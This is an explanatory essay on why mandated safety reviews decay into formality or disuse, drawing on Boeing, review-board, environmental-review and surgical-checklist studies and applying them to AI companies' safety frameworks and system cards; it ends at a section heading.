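# Why mandated safety reviews decay into formality or disuse

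## What a mandated safety review is and how it can decay

A mandated safety review is an examination of risk that a law, a regulator or an organisation's own published rule requires before or after a decision. Surgical teams do one before the first incision, ministries before issuing a new regulation, and developers of the most capable AI models before a release. The purpose is to find dangers while there is still time to act. These reviews often work, but many turn into paperwork, or people bypass them or stop doing them. Since the 1970s, sociologists have tried to explain why organisations let this happen.

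One example comes from Boeing's factory in South Carolina, where workers assemble the 787 airliner. A required test there confirms adequate bonding and grounding where the wings join the fuselage. In 2024 a worker noticed an irregularity in this test and told a manager. Boeing investigated and found that several people had been "not performing a required test, but recording the work as having been completed", according to an email from the head of the 787 programme quoted by Fortune (2024). The company informed the Federal Aviation Administration, which opened an investigation, and Michigan Public (2024) reported that Boeing was re-inspecting aircraft. Boeing's engineers saw no immediate danger to flights. Because the records showed the test as completed, the problem was found only when a worker noticed it on the factory floor.

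### The main kinds of review

Reviews look very different from one field to the next.

- A safety checklist is a short list of steps that a team confirms at fixed moments, for example before surgery or before take-off. It is the smallest kind of review and the one that people repeat most often.
- A regulatory impact assessment is a government's written estimate of the costs, benefits and alternatives of a proposed rule. Some governments add a post-implementation review, which is a scheduled check, some years after the rule takes effect, of whether it works.
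- An environmental impact statement is the full study that United States law requires for federal actions with significant environmental effects. The law behind it is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970. More than 25 states and over 80 countries have since imitated it, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a study by the White House office that oversees the law.
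- A corporate risk committee is a group of directors or senior managers who examine a company's main dangers and advise its board. Some AI companies have safety boards that do a similar job.
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts. The British military had one for its Nimrod aircraft, one of which it lost with everyone aboard in 2006.
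- A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Most frameworks name capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023, and by March 2025 there were twelve, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models.
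- A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model's dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release or wide use. Companies usually report the results in a system card, the document that they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

### The working parts, and how each one fails

Despite these differences, a review has the same six parts: a trigger, evidence, a judgement, a consequence, a record and a later re-examination. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), a report to Congress by its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an undercover investigation of American medical research that illustrates several of them. The investigators invented a company, a researcher with forged credentials and a surgical healing device. They then sent a plan for human trials to three real institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research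 on people.

The trigger is the condition that makes a review, or a stricter level of review, compulsory. Under American device law, a "significant risk" device needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before trials start, while other devices need only a board's approval. A trigger fails when a danger exists but no review starts, or when a milder review replaces a strict one. The investigators also set up a fake review board, and a real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. Because the trials were private and involved no product that the FDA regulates, the fake board could have approved the site without registering with any federal agency. A trigger can also come too late, a common complaint about environmental reviews in the Council on Environmental Quality's study.

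Evidence is whatever the reviewers look at, and this part of a review fails when nobody gathers the evidence or nobody checks it. One of the three boards received a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device, and did not try to verify it. A search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance.

Reviewers then have to judge the plan. The board that skipped the search voted unanimously to approve the trial and described the plan in its minutes as "probably very safe". An employee of the second board called the plan "junk", and a member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". All three boards reviewed the same fictitious device under the same federal rules, so the difference must come mostly from how carefully they examined it.

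A review's consequence is what its judgement allows or forbids. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability: outsiders can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose penalties. In Rost's own rating, the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices is strong on all three, partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. If the body can't impose penalties, a review is only a discussion. In METR's count, eight of the twelve AI safety frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, seven included conditions for halting development, and three (those of Cohere, xAI and Nvidia) included neither.

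The record lets other people check the review afterwards. The Boeing case shows the record's weakness, which is why researchers distinguish it from fidelity, meaning how closely people perform a procedure as its designers intended. A signed form is fairly weak evidence of fidelity. The same doubt applies to AI developers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework, and proposes that independent reviewers check.

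The last part is re-examination, when someone compares the forecast with what happened or asks whether the procedure still fits the work. Most participants in the Council on Environmental Quality's study thought agencies should monitor a project's actual effects once it is under way, to see whether the protective measures work and to test the original predictions. When this part fails, wrong forecasts go uncorrected and old rules stay in force. A construction safety coordinator described one policy that no longer matched the work as "generic and outdated". The remark comes from research that AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) summarises for Australian safety professionals.

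### Three forms of decay

A review has decayed into formality when people still carry it out and record it but it no longer affects what anyone decides. The Council on Environmental Quality found that some agencies treated the environmental statement as an end in itself, so the exercise could become "producing a document to no specific end".

A review has fallen into disuse when the rules still require it but people skip, avoid or never complete it. The GAO investigation found an example at the Department of Health and Human Services. Researchers who apply for federal money must name a review board, and the law requires the department to consider whether that board is adequate, but the department did not. The director of the office responsible told Kutz's team that it would need more staff to do this, and the department had approved an application from a company that did not exist. *Evaluating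 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that xAI released its AI model Grok 4 without a model card (a document much like a system card), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The Boeing test is also a case of disuse, even though the false records made it look like a working review.

In the remaining form of decay, the organisation still follows the rule, but the rule itself has been weakened. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven AI developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks grew. These figures call for some caution because Zhu was the only human coder, and language models did the first coding and all the reliability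 checks. Still, the share stayed between 67% and 78% when Zhu left out any one company.

When a company loosens its promises, an auditor who compares its conduct with the current text will use the looser promises as the baseline and may report full compliance.

### Telling decay from simplification

Some requirements deserve to be dropped, so dropping one is not always a sign of decay. The construction research found that companies add rules easily, especially after an accident, but struggle to remove them. A serious event on one site can lead to a blanket requirement that also covers sites without the risk. Pointless forms waste workers' time, and enough of them make workers cynical, so they may start to treat the useful forms the same way. Cutting a step can therefore make a review stronger.

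One way to tell whether a review has decayed is to ask whether a bad finding still changes a decision. If nobody can name the last time one did, there is reason to worry. Whether a finding can change the decision often depends on when the review happens. The Council on Environmental Quality found that some agencies consulted the public only after they had effectively decided, when no finding could have mattered much. Opposition then hardened, and agencies could end up writing documents to survive a lawsuit, which cost more and were not necessarily better.

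Another check is whether anyone can still fail. The pass rate alone can't show this, because proposals dropped early never appear as failed reviews, and agency managers who had learned to use NEPA told the Council that it made poor proposals easier to discourage. Submitting a case that ought to fail, as the GAO did with three boards, gives much better evidence. Two boards rejected it and one approved it, which shows that one board's approval had come to mean very little and that refusal was still possible elsewhere. It doesn't show that a third of all boards would approve anything, since the sample was tiny and the investigators picked boards with light initial paperwork.

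When a requirement is removed, it also helps to ask what it guarded against and what guards against that now. If a building firm deletes a policy for work it no longer does, nothing needs to replace it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 dropped. That could be simplification if something else now triggers the stronger safeguards. If nothing does, it is decay, even if the document is tidier.

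### Why organisations keep reviews that do nothing

Organisations keep empty reviews even though they cost money. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan gave the classic explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt formal procedures not only to coordinate their work but also because laws, courts, professions and public opinion treat such procedures as the mark of a responsible organisation. Having them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work.

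This creates a conflict. General rules fit particular jobs badly, and they can take up effort without helping to get the job done. An organisation could refuse the rule, but it would lose support. It could admit that the rule does not fit, or promise to reform, but either would discredit its current structure. Instead, it tends to keep the official procedure while letting daily practice diverge from it, a gap known as decoupling.

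Inspection threatens such an arrangement because a good inspector would find the gap. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected decoupled organisations to minimise inspection or turn it into a ceremony. They expected outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees to go along, because accepting credentials at face value is more comfortable than checking them. This can happen without anyone lying. People assume, often correctly, that their colleagues are acting in good faith.

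The theory fits best where outsiders cannot easily judge the product, as with schools. Safety reviews look like an extreme case, because their product is an accident that does not occur. But Meyer and Rowan only illustrated their propositions and did not test them. Zhu's data provide one small test. If companies decouple, they should be more open in their public accounts of a revision about what they added or tightened than about what they loosened. Zhu found that companies did not clearly identify 70% of weakened commitments in these accounts, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer intent from this, since changelog writers may just be keener on the new material.

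Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the gap between policy and practice had drawn attention away from a second kind of decoupling, which they considered more common and more consequential. In this kind, people follow the procedure faithfully, but the procedure is no longer connected to its purpose. In construction, for example, firms may count total recordable injuries correctly but use the total as a guide to the risk of serious injury, which the evidence does not support. Bromley and Powell expected such organisations to grow more complicated, reform themselves endlessly and divert resources from their main goals.

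The distinction affects which remedy will work. Closer inspection would probably have caught the missing Boeing tests much sooner, but it would only make the injury count more accurate, and the count would still be the wrong measure.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* traces the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability. Audits spread well beyond company accounts, to medicine, technology, teaching and the environment. The book's subtitle, "Rituals of Verification", reflects its argument. Auditors can rarely watch the work itself, so they tend to examine the organisation's own controls and paperwork, and the public gets reassurance that may have little to do with how well the work goes. A ritual can still be of some use, since even Boeing's false entries gave someone a definite claim to compare with the aircraft.

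### Limits of the evidence

Most of what researchers know about decay comes from failures. After a crash or a death in a drug trial, investigators can read the minutes and question the staff, but nobody investigates a review that stopped a bad project early. A collection of such failures can show how reviews fail, but not how often. The Council on Environmental Quality, by contrast, judged NEPA a success overall in a study that drew on the views of both supporters and critics of the law. That study may be biased toward success, because the Council was in charge of making the law work.

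Decay is also hard to establish because it happens over time. An inspector who visits once and finds that a review is a formality cannot know whether it was ever more than that. Few studies follow one procedure for years. Zhu's study compares successive versions of AI safety frameworks, but it tracks the wording of the companies' promises and doesn't show what they did under them.

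## How a completed form replaces the check: surgical checklists

Surgery is one of the few fields where researchers can watch a mandated safety review and compare it with the completed form. The review takes a few minutes, and thousands of hospitals use much the same checklist. Surgeons and researchers drew it up from guidelines that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud at three pauses.

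- Sign-in comes before the anaesthetic. At least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the procedure and the patient's consent, and check for allergies, breathing risks and possible heavy bleeding.
- Time-out comes just before the first cut. All team members give their name and role, the team confirms the patient and the site again, and the surgeon describes the critical steps. Someone also confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics needed within the past hour.
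- Sign-out comes before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms the count of needles, sponges and instruments and the labels on any specimens, and the team discusses what to watch for during recovery.

Speaking aloud matters because one person often knows something that the others don't. *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* (Aouicha, Tlili and colleagues, 2026) includes a nurse's account of such a case. The team was about to give a patient penicillin when the patient mentioned, during sign-in, having had a severe reaction to it. The reaction was not recorded in the patient's file.

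### A large effect in eight hospitals, a small one in Ontario

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tried the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). They followed 3,733 patients before its introduction and 3,955 afterwards. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%.

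The comparison had no control group, so other changes may have contributed. Besides the form, each hospital had a local project leader, support from its managers, staff training, a visit from the main investigators and a report on its own weak spots. Even with this support, Haynes and colleagues found that only 56.7% of patients received all six of the basic safety measures tracked in the study, up from 34.2%.

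Governments still acted quickly. England and Wales made the checklist compulsory in January 2009. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it from July 2010, and hospitals across the province reported using it in at least 98% of operations from then on. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), which compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted a checklist, found no statistically significant change in deaths (0.71% before, 0.65% after) or complications (3.86% before, 3.82% after).

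Either the checklist does little in ordinary hospitals, or the hospitals weren't really using it. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, argued for the second explanation in an editorial published with the study. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes the main passages. Leape wrote that "gaming is universal" and that whoever has to document a required checklist will make sure all the boxes are ticked. He wrote that true compliance was "undoubtedly much lower than the reported 98%". He also noted that 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist used a standard version unchanged, which he took as a sign that their teams had never worked on it together. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Leape added in the editorial that even full use would probably not have shown an effect within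 three months.

The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped design the checklist and so had a stake in the answer, agreed on both points. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, he added that the study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

The objection about the study's size is partly right. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher, which rules out anything like the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009, but not the 18% fall that Gawande cites from 74 American veterans' hospitals, where staff had team training. The objection about time is weaker. Urbach and colleagues measured outcomes from the third to the sixth month after each hospital introduced the checklist, and got similar results with longer periods.

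Urbach and colleagues accepted that poor adherence to the checklist might explain their result, but they also suggested that the earlier trials had overstated the benefit, since people may work better when they know researchers are watching. Their data can't settle whether poor adherence was the cause, because nobody had observed the operations to see whether teams used the checklist. Gawande compared this to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug.

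### Why nurses ticked the boxes before surgery

Some years later, Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) watched 51 operations over 185 hours at a large teaching hospital in Ontario and questioned nurses on the spot. Nancy Baxter had also worked on the province-wide study. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* shows, step by step, how a hospital can arrive at a figure close to 100%.

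The ministry linked checklist compliance to its funding decisions. The hospital had to report only the percentage of operations in which a team had performed the checklist, and nobody audited that figure.

The hospital took the number from a compliance form that was separate from the checklist and kept in the electronic patient record. The circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area and keeps the records, filled in this form. Under hospital policy and professional standards, nurses were to do so only after they had seen the team complete the tasks.

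The software made it difficult to give an honest "no". It highlighted the "yes" fields in red. Nurses could tick "no", but most did not consider it a workable answer, and some did not consider it an answer at all. One wrote in a survey that unless staff indicated "yes", "the chart cannot be completed".

When a box was left empty, the system flagged an error and sent an alert, sometimes weeks later, to the nurse who had finished the chart. That nurse might not have been in the room when the check was due. One nurse said that by then you no longer remember what happened, so "you'll always say 'yes'". Nurses saw no point in asking the surgeon, who would say that of course the team had done it.

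The nurses often ticked every box early, while they had the record open for other reasons. One researcher saw a fully ticked form while the team was still putting the patient to sleep. The nurse explained that the team "always" ran the checklist and that the hospital had a 100% goal for accurate charts. Yet the nurses agreed that "we never do debriefs" (the hospital's term for the last pause). The debrief boxes were ticked on every form they showed the researchers.

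Nurses had little power to make the record accurate. Surgeons generally led the checklist, and some staff described them as rude or hostile to nurses. Facey and colleagues never saw a surgeon stop to check that the nurse could keep track. They call this a moral hazard, in which one person takes a risk and others bear the consequences. A surgeon who skipped a step faced no penalty, while the nurse who recorded it as done risked a charge of professional misconduct.

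This makes Leape's suspicion much more plausible but doesn't prove it. The researchers studied one hospital, at least seven years after the mandate began, and don't report how many of the 51 forms nurses had filled in early. Their study explains how a false figure could arise in Ontario, but it doesn't show how inaccurate the 98% was.

### Recorded use and observed use

Most hospital statistics measure compliance by whether a form exists or somebody has ticked it. It is harder to measure how closely staff followed the procedure.

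*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video and sound from 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the ticks in the patients' electronic records. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* (Bekos, Bodner-Adler and colleagues, 2022) looked for the paper form in the charts of 103 patients in Vienna, then checked whether it had any blanks. *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project* (Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues) followed 6,714 patients at five English hospitals and noted which of the checklist's three pauses each team completed. In all three studies, the result depended heavily on how compliance was measured.

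| Study | Easier measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues, England | At least one pause completed: 96.7% of operations | All three pauses completed: 62.1% |
| Bekos and colleagues, Vienna | Form present in the chart: 93% of operations | Every box ticked: 22% |
| Møller and colleagues, Copenhagen | Items ticked in the record: 89% on average | Items spoken aloud at the right time: 47% |

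Only the Copenhagen study compares the record of a check with the check itself. Its reviewers counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud, so the 47% leaves out items that staff checked silently. But the staff had agreed to the recording, so they may have been more careful than usual.

Staff appear to have ticked whole blocks of items at a time, though Møller and colleagues did not record why. For sign-in, 31 of the 45 records had nearly every item marked complete, and the other 14 had mostly blanks for the anaesthetic items. On the video, no team spoke more than 60% of the sign-in items.

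A tick for the sign-out, the last pause in the checklist, was weak evidence that it had happened. The video showed a sign-out in 36 of the 45 operations (80%), while the records listed one in 42 (93%). Even if all 36 real sign-outs were recorded, only 86% of the recorded sign-outs took place, compared with the 80% average across all operations.

Both Vienna figures come from paper records, so Bekos and colleagues could not tell whether a blank meant a missed check or a missed tick. The observations in Ontario and Copenhagen suggest that the opposite error, ticking the list without doing the checks, is fairly common, though Bekos and colleagues considered it "highly unlikely". If so, the 22% may even be a healthier sign than a perfect score, since staff evidently could leave a box empty.

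Similar gaps have turned up elsewhere. Leape's editorial cited a British observational study in which teams complied with the pre-surgery checks in 55% of cases and the post-surgery checks in 9%. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) describes how hospitals in the state reported that the checklist was standard practice, while a statewide survey found its use inconsistent.

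### How use declines over the months

Bashford, Reshamwalla and colleagues (2014), in *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital*, provide a rare monthly series of checklist use. In April 2012 they introduced the checklist in the plastic surgery department of Yekatit 12 Hospital, Addis Ababa, after the department had spent five months adapting it. Staff had a day of training and role play, and volunteers supported them in the operating rooms for two weeks.

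| Month in 2012 | Operations under general anaesthetic | Dated checklists found | Share | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April (from the 24th) | 18 | 3 | 17% | 1 |
| May | 46 | 41 | 89% | 14 |
| June | 39 | 24 | 62% | 7 |
| July | 34 | 19 | 56% | 2 |
| August | 45 | 24 | 53% | 7 |
| September | 33 | 8 | 24% | 0 |
| October | 36 | 15 | 42% | 2 |
| November | 38 | 7 | 18% | 1 |

Checklist use fell from 89% in May to 18% in November, with a partial recovery in October. Bashford and colleagues suggest causes such as staff turnover, a feeling that the improvement was already complete, or a shortage of printed forms and even pens. Cynicism doesn't seem to explain the decline, because after the first month all 16 staff who returned a questionnaire said the checklist improved patient safety and that they would want it used for their own operation.

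The table probably overstates the decline because it leaves out 46 undated checklists. If all of them came from the last three months, which is unlikely, use in that period would have been about 71% and there would be no decline. Staff also said that they had filed some forms in patients' notes, and that the logbook included short operations for which the department did not require a checklist.

The dates are missing because staff insisted, when the department adapted the checklist, that it have no space for a signature or a date. They feared that anyone who signed would be blamed if a mistake came to light. Leaving out both made the form easier to accept but harder to check.

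In the longer Tunisian study, Aouicha and colleagues sampled 40 patient files a month for 19 months at a university hospital, starting with a 15-month programme of training and support. The share of files containing a checklist peaked at 60% after eight months. It averaged 42.5% over the programme and 29.4% over the four months that followed. The researchers do not claim that the end of the support caused the drop, and some of the decline probably began earlier, since the peak came well before the programme ended. A nurse manager explained skipped checklists by saying, "Nobody checks if we do it or not."

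At the hospitals in Addis Ababa and Tunisia, nobody made staff account for missing forms, so when staff used the checklist less, the recorded numbers fell and managers could see the disuse. The Ontario hospital followed up on every empty box, and staff kept filling in the boxes while hardly ever holding the debriefs, which is formality. The comparison covers only three hospitals in three very different health systems, so it can't prove that pressure to complete the record turns disuse into formality, but it fits the reasons the Ontario nurses gave.

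### Why teams drop the last pause

Teams skip sign-out more often than the other pauses. In England, they completed it in 64.3% of operations. In Tunisia, it had only five of the 19 items but accounted for 54.8% of missing ticks. In Addis Ababa, it was entirely blank on 21% of forms.

One problem with sign-out is that nothing has to wait for it. An anaesthetist can hold back the anaesthetic until the team has finished sign-in, and a surgeon can hold back the first cut until the end of time-out. Bekos and colleagues point out that sign-out isn't tied to an event like these, so people are unsure when to do it. It also comes when everyone has other work. According to Mayer and colleagues, the anaesthetist wants to wake the patient and take them to recovery, while the surgeon and nurses want to prepare for the next case. Nurses in Ontario said that many people, including the surgeon, had often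 left the room by then.

A check can also be forgotten when nobody is responsible for leading it. At the Ethiopian hospital, the anaesthetist led sign-in and the whole team took part in time-out, but nobody was assigned to lead sign-out, and staff often remembered it only after the patient had left.

Staff can tick every item at this stage without having done every check. The Ethiopian form had an item for whether staff had completed the counts of sponges and instruments, and they rarely left it blank when they did the sign-out. But in interviews they said they usually didn't count. Instead, the surgeon looked into the wound and told the person with the form that it was clear, so the form recorded a count that no one had made. Staff thought looking was enough for small or shallow wounds, and they did count during operations such as cleft palate repair, where they considered it important.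 They may have been right, in which case the item needed rewording.

Not every omission is a loss, either. This department most often skipped the introduction of team members by name and role, but the staff had worked together for a long time and already knew one another.

### Whether completed checklists save lives

Completed checklists go with better results, which is surprising if ticking is so unreliable. In 2012 van Klei, Hoff and colleagues reported on 25,513 adult patients at a Dutch university hospital. After the hospital introduced the checklist, the adjusted odds of death within 30 days were 15% lower. Only patients with a fully completed checklist showed the benefit. Their odds ratio was 0.44, meaning their odds of death were less than half as high. The ratio was 1.09 for partly completed checklists and 1.16 for missing ones, neither reliably different from 1, the value for no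 difference.

Better survival among patients with completed checklists doesn't prove that completing the checklist saves lives, because teams don't skip checklists at random. The Tunisian hospital used them in 48.1% of planned operations but only 10.1% of emergencies. Emergency patients are also far more likely to die. In Ontario, before the checklist was introduced, 4.51% of them died, compared with 0.71% of all patients. A group with completed checklists will therefore include more patients who would have survived anyway. A death during surgery could also leave the form incomplete, because the team may never reach the last pause.

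Van Klei and colleagues adjusted for patients' characteristics, other illnesses and type of surgery. Urbach and colleagues quote more extreme ratios from the same study, 0.23 for complete checklists and 1.57 for missing ones, which are apparently the unadjusted figures. If so, known differences between patients explained a good part of the gap, and differences missing from hospital records, such as how rushed the team was, may explain more. The result for partial checklists also raises doubts, because if the separate checks protect patients, doing most of them should help at least a little. However, this group might include lists with almost nothing ticked.

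The English study found a smaller effect in the same direction. After adjusting for each patient's predicted risk and whether the operation was an emergency, Mayer and colleagues found that the odds of a complication were 43% lower when teams completed all three pauses than when they completed none. They found no link with deaths, but the death rate was only 0.9%, so the study was probably too small to detect one. They estimated that fully completing the checklist in every operation would cut complications by 14%, but called this figure crude and probably too high. They could not tell to what extent a completed checklist was simply a sign of a team that already took safety seriously.

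So the checklist probably does help when a team actually carries it out, though by less than the Dutch figures suggest. That is a reason to want teams to follow it more faithfully. But demanding more completed forms may not bring that benefit, because the demand may make a completed form weaker evidence that the team did the checks.

### How the record separates from the act

At the Ontario hospital, this happened without anyone planning it, because each person responded sensibly to what the next one up could see. The ministry couldn't see into operating rooms, so it asked for a compliance percentage. The hospital could calculate one from the forms, so its managers followed up any boxes left empty. They couldn't tell from a form whether a conversation had been skipped. The nurse filling it in could answer "yes" in a second, while any other answer meant an error report or an awkward talk with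 a surgeon.

Dividing the work made this more likely. The surgeon led the checklist and could have improved the review, but only the nurse, who recorded it, got in trouble over the record. The nurse couldn't improve the review, so the only way to avoid trouble was to fix the record.

When almost every hospital reports 98% or more, the ministry can't tell careful hospitals from careless ones or notice a decline. The nurses knew that debriefs weren't happening, but the form didn't show it. Enforcing the form more strictly would raise the reported number further. Hospitals need some way to see how the checks are done, such as observers or video feedback, and possibly a shorter checklist.

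Records can be useful, and they are most trustworthy when the person filling them in can write "no" without being penalized. In the English study, full-time researchers with no target to meet collected the data on completed pauses. Their figures varied widely from case to case, and the variation was related to patient outcomes.

### What would show the same in AI system cards

AI companies' system cards carry the same risk. Outsiders can read the card but rarely see the testing, and a company that has promised certain tests has a reason to report them as done. Someone would have to investigate whether the cards have stopped accurately reflecting the tests, and could use the hospital studies to decide where to look.

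Checking dates would be a good place to start. The equivalent of ticking boxes before surgery would be a card that describes a test as complete when the company's logs show that it ran later, only in part, or on an earlier version of the model. Another sign would be that staff drafted the conclusions before the results came in.

Another sign would be that a company never reports a missed test. Researchers could count how often a company's cards, over several years, disclose that it skipped a promised test or ran out of time. Some disclosures would be reassuring, like the blanks in Vienna. A record with none might reflect good work, but if employees privately described rushed or abandoned tests, it would look much like Ontario's 98%.

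It would also help to know who writes the card. If the writers can't order a test to be repeated or delay a release, they are in the same position as the circulating nurse. The hospital evidence suggests that if companies neglect any part of the process, it will be the checks they promise to do after the release, when no further step depends on the result.

The most convincing evidence would come from a comparison like the one in Copenhagen. An independent reviewer would check a random sample of statements from a system card against the raw test logs. A close match would be strong evidence against this kind of decay. Unlike a ticked box on a hospital form, which leaves nothing to reproduce, many system cards give detailed results, and outsiders can try to reproduce some of them once the model is public.

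## How years without accidents weaken a review

A review can also weaken because it works. If it prevents accidents, the people who pay for it and sit through it see only years without accidents, which look the same whether the review is controlling a serious danger or there was never much danger to begin with. The record can therefore mislead them even if nobody has falsified it.

### What a clean record can prove

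In a made-up example, an accident costs 50, and a review costs 1 per period and prevents every accident. The manager who pays for the review doesn't know the risk, so she estimates it from experience using Laplace's rule of succession. After n periods without an accident, she puts the chance of one in the next period at 1/(n + 2).

At the start the estimate is 1/2, so she expects to lose 25 per period without the review and readily pays 1 to avoid that. The review looks worthwhile as long as the expected loss, 50/(n + 2), is more than 1. After 48 clean periods, the expected loss equals the cost of the review. After the 49th, it is 50/51, or about 0.98, and she concludes that the review is no longer worth its cost.

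She drops the review after the 49th period whatever the true risk is. That is the right decision if the risk is one in a million, but if one unreviewed period in ten would bring an accident, she gives up a review that saves 5 per period on average. She mistakenly treats the clean periods as evidence of what would happen without the review, when every one of them included a review. To find out what the review is worth, she would have to look at similar places that have no review, or at the dangers this one has caught.

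When a review clearly catches a hazard, that is good evidence that the review works. The Tunisian team's discovery of a penicillin allergy during sign-in was better evidence for the checklist than any number of uneventful operations. In many fields, though, people can dispute whether a review caught anything. When a committee sends back a design, nobody finds out whether the design would have failed.

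Even when no review was in place, years without accidents are weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. Many of those responsible for the Nimrod aircraft assumed it was "safe anyway" after some thirty years of flying. But if the risk of an accident is 1 in 100 per year, the chance of 30 years without one is 0.99^30, or 74%. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 97%. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should still give the higher one a 43% chance after 30 years without an accident. The record does count against much larger risks, since at 1 in 10 per year only about 4% of 30-year periods would be free of accidents. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 100 per year with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without an accident.

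### Why people miss what they rarely see

Even if the manager keeps the review, her reviewers will spend nearly all their time finding nothing, and this seems to make them more likely to miss the danger when it comes. The evidence is mostly from experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target in a cluttered picture.

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The researchers suggested that people who repeatedly and correctly answer "nothing there" begin to give up the search sooner.

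Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults who looked for a tool among other objects. They got nearly the same result, except that the misses mostly disappeared among the half of participants who had a key for correcting their previous answer. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had usually seen the rare target but pressed "absent" too fast.

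The strongest evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of the cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session, knowing it was a study.

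| Experiment | Missed when half the cases had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, laboratory | 7% | 30% (1 case in 100) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 31% (1 in 50) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% (1 in 50) |
| Evans and colleagues, breast screening | 12% | 30% (about 1 in 100) |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic, and all six readers in the later session found seven of them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but argue that radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder when they believed the patients were real.

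The correction key is only a partial answer. Only ten people had it, so the remaining rise from 4% to 10% could be real even though it wasn't statistically significant. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still often miss some kinds of rare target when they can correct themselves. Fleck and Mitroff also say that radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds over a scan, so hasty key-pressing can't explain much of what happened in the clinic.

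Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications. They measured separately how well people can tell a target from a harmless object and how much evidence people want before reporting a target. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell the two apart did not reliably change. The shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, which can mean that weak results went unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are the more likely reason.

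Other explanations are still possible. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. Whatever the cause, the effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and the only one that helped was to mix in short bursts of frequent targets and tell people how they had done. It also produced more false alarms.

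A committee with a week to read a safety file has more time for second thoughts than a person scanning pictures at three seconds each, so giving up early probably matters less for the committee. Reluctance to raise an objection could matter just as much for both. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each picture whether they had been right, and when targets are rare, people nearly always learn that nothing was there. A reviewer who approves a project and then hears of no accident gets similar feedback, but much later. It is unclear whether slow feedback has the same effect, because almost all the experiments gave feedback immediately or not at all.

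### How a known fault becomes normal

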